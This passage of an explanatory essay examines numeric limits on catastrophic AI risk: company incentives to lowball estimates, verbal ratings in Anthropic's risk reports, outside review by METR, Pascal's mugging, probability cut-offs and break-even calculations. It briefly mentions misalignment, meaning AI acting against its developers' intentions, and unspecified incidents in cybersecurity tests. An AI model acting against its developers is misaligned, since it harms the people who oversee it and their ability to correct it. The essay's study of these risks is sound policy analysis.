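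The main objection is that nobody can estimate these risks reliably, which Koessler and colleagues accept. They also warn that a limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and the uncertainty makes this easy. Suppose a company multiplies the probabilities of six steps and gets a risk of 1 in 1,000, but the limit is 1 in 10,000. It could meet the limit by lowering each probability by about a third, for example from 60 to 41 percent. An outsider would struggle to show that any one of these changes was dishonest.

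One suggested remedy is to ask outside assessors about only one step each. This would make it harder for them to work backward from a desired answer, but the overall estimate would still be too low if they all leaned toward low numbers.

Regulators would also have to decide whether the limit applies to each company or to all companies combined. If ten companies each have a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the combined risk is about 1 in 1,000 per year. Regulators could instead limit only the risk that a new model adds to the existing risk. But if companies can count their competitors' future models as part of the existing risk, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

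For now, Koessler and colleagues want risk limits to inform decisions, not determine them. The limits would mainly help set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company must add safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published policies with such thresholds by 2024. One of Anthropic's current thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Testers can measure a model's abilities more reliably than the probability of a catastrophe, but a capability threshold doesn't show how much risk remains once safeguards are in place.

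This seems a sensible compromise while the estimates are so poor. If a company does report a number, regulators should check estimates just below the limit most carefully.

### Official reports that use words

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act, asks them to estimate the probability and severity of large-scale harm, but accepts verbal ratings as well as numbers. It also asks companies to define levels of risk in advance, mainly by what a model can do, and to explain which levels they consider acceptable.

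Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes regular assessments of catastrophic risk and gives its overall conclusions in words, without a probability. In February 2026, it called the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe "very low but not negligible." In April, it called the risk from a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, "very low, but higher than for previous models."

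In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised the risk rating for misalignment, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions, to "low." The company's September 1 *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 states that "the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment of our models remains low." It rates the catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "low, but still not negligible."

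Readers can't tell from these words whether the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold in August. Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, and said its arguments "likely still supported a lower risk designation." It is reasonable to raise a low estimate because of doubt about the argument behind it, but the size of the increase matters.

Verbal ratings cause more trouble when an argument multiplies them. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an online commentary, explains that the August report divides the risk by kind of misalignment and treats each part as a product of three factors. For misalignment that Anthropic already knows about, the ratings are "high," "low" and "low." If "high" means nearly certain, the product is about 1 in 100 when "low" means 10 percent, but about 1 in 10,000 when "low" means 1 percent. The report's wording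 allows both readings, and they could lead to different decisions.

Outside reviewers can still test the reasoning. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk from AI automating research was very low, and kept that conclusion when it updated the review. This does not show that the risk was higher than "very low." In September, Anthropic said METR's tests of Mythos 5.1 were consistent with Anthropic's own rating of "low" for the same kind of risk.

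It's also unclear what should happen when a risk rating changes. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic did not plan to release its strongest internal model but was not broadly slowing development. Readers can't check either decision against a risk limit.

Anthropic could reasonably say that a precise number would suggest knowledge it doesn't have. A wide range, such as 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, would avoid this and still let a government compare the estimate with a limit. The company would also have to say what the range refers to. Its misalignment rating covers actions that would "substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe," so it would have to estimate the probability of the catastrophe itself separately.

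### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

A government could compare expected values instead of setting a limit. It would multiply the harm from a catastrophe by the amount a policy reduces its probability, then compare the product with the policy's cost. This works well for most risks, but can give strange results when the probability is tiny and the possible loss is enormous.

In Pascal's mugging, a problem that Eliezer Yudkowsky named in 2007, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to bring you a fortune tomorrow. You think there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that the promise is true. The stranger then offers 10 trillion times what is in the wallet, so handing over the wallet has a positive expected value. If you lower the probability, the stranger can promise more. Believing larger promises less solves the problem only if your probability falls at least as fast as the promised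 reward grows.

The number of people alive limits how much spending a small probability of AI catastrophe can justify. If the probability is 1 in 30 million, a catastrophe that would kill 800 million people causes about 27 expected deaths, which would not justify unlimited spending. The limit is much higher if the calculation includes future generations. Suppose extinction would prevent 10 quadrillion future lives. A policy that lowered the probability of extinction by one in a trillion would then save 10,000 lives on average, and could outweigh almost anything else a government does.

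Nobody can estimate an effect of one in a trillion, or even be confident of its direction. A rule meant to make AI safer might slightly increase the danger, for example by moving development to a less careful country. If that is as likely as the rule helping, the expected benefit disappears.

This objection is weak against someone who puts the risk at 2 percent or 1 in 1,000, since people guard against a much smaller risk each time they put on a seat belt. It is strongest against someone who thinks the risk is below one in a billion but still wants costly action for the sake of future generations.

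### Ignoring everything below a cut-off

A simple way to avoid Pascal's mugging is to treat every probability below some cut-off as zero, but whether to act then depends on how people divide up the risks.

Suppose a government ignores any risk below 1 in 10,000, and its advisers list 1,000 separate ways that AI could cause a catastrophe this century. Each has a 1 in 100,000 chance and is independent of the others. The government ignores all of them, because each is ten times smaller than the cut-off. But the chance that at least one happens is

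1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1000 ≈ 0.00995, or about 1 percent.

Together, the risks have a probability of about 1%, a hundred times the cut-off. If the advisers had presented them as one risk, the government would have had to consider it. The expected number of deaths is the same either way. If each catastrophe would kill 800 million people, each risk accounts for 8,000 expected deaths, and all of them together account for about 8 million.

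Dividing a risk by time has the same effect. A 1 percent risk over a year is about 1 in 36,000 per day, so a government that assessed the risk one day at a time could ignore it each time. Similarly, a company could assess each new model separately and find that no single model poses enough risk to matter.

Regulators make limits stricter when they divide a risk more finely, as aviation regulators did when they divided one allowance among about 100 possible failures. Koessler and colleagues describe the reverse for US rocket launches. The rules once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, close to the old total of 90.

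The same approach would work for AI if everyone agreed on what to include in the total risk. The total could cover one model, one company, all AI or every technology, and each choice would give a different limit. The list of possible disasters also has no natural end, so adding more speculative ones could push any total over the limit. A cut-off is still useful for deciding what to study first, as long as someone also estimates the combined risk of everything below it.

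### If forecasters can't tell small numbers apart

Some supporters of the precautionary principle, which favors caution when a danger is uncertain, would treat very low forecasts as if they were higher. According to Morris, they argue that if we don't know whether forecasters can distinguish 0.001 percent from 0.000001 percent, we should treat a forecast of 0.000001 percent as if it were 0.001 percent.

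For a catastrophe that kills 800 million people, a probability of 1 in 100,000 means 8,000 expected deaths, and a probability of 1 in 100 million means 8. At the UK Health and Safety Executive's £1 million per death, removing the risk would be worth £8 billion at the higher probability and £8 million at the lower one.

The Forecasting Research Institute treats forecasters' ability to compare such small probabilities as a question for experiments. The arithmetic supports this, because the right estimate depends on how many forecasters are wrong. If half of the people who say 0.000001 percent should have said 0.001 percent, the correct average is about 0.0005 percent, and the precautionary figure of 0.001 percent is only twice as high. If one in 1,000 of them should have said 0.001 percent, the correct average is about 0.000002 percent, and the precautionary figure is 500 times too high.

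Stan Pinsent, replying to Morris's post, thought people more often overestimate very small probabilities than underestimate them. People rarely think about probabilities as small as 0.000001 percent, so they may say 0.001 percent instead. A few estimates that are too low would also have little effect on a median.

That is plausible when people answer in percentages. But when the XPT's organizers asked the public for answers in the 1-in-X format, the median fell to 1 in 30 million, so the direction of the error may depend on how the researcher asks. Until someone measures that error, a government should treat a forecast of 0.000001 percent as weak evidence of a small risk, and should not automatically replace it with a number a thousand times larger.

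### Does the decision change?

A government may not need to know the exact probability. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger suggested checking whether a decision would change if the risk were 3 percent rather than 0.3 percent. If it would, the right choice is uncertain, because current methods can't reliably distinguish between the two.

To apply the test, calculate the probability at which a policy is just worth its cost:

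break-even probability = cost / (deaths × value of preventing a death × share of the risk removed).

The table does this for three invented policies, using 800 million deaths and HSE's £1 million per death.

| Policy | Cost | Share of risk removed | Break-even probability | Between 0.3% and 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | £20 billion | 10% | 0.025% | Adopt |
| Limit on training runs | £1 trillion | 10% | 1.25% | Uncertain |
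| Long halt to development | £20 trillion | 50% | 5% | Reject |

People who disagree about the risk by a factor of ten can still agree to adopt the testing and reject the halt. They would disagree only about the limit on training runs, so better forecasts would be most valuable for that decision. Meanwhile, the government could try a smaller or temporary version of the limit.

The share of the risk that a policy removes may be even harder to estimate than the risk itself. If the testing removed only 0.5 percent of the risk, its break-even probability would rise to 0.5 percent, and the choice about testing would become uncertain too. A government should therefore vary both estimates in its calculations.

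The range should also widen when some informed estimates fall outside it. The XPT superforecasters' 2.13 percent and the experts' 12 percent are both above the break-even probability for the limit on training runs, but only the experts' estimate is above the one for the halt. If the range includes both forecasts, the halt becomes the uncertain choice.
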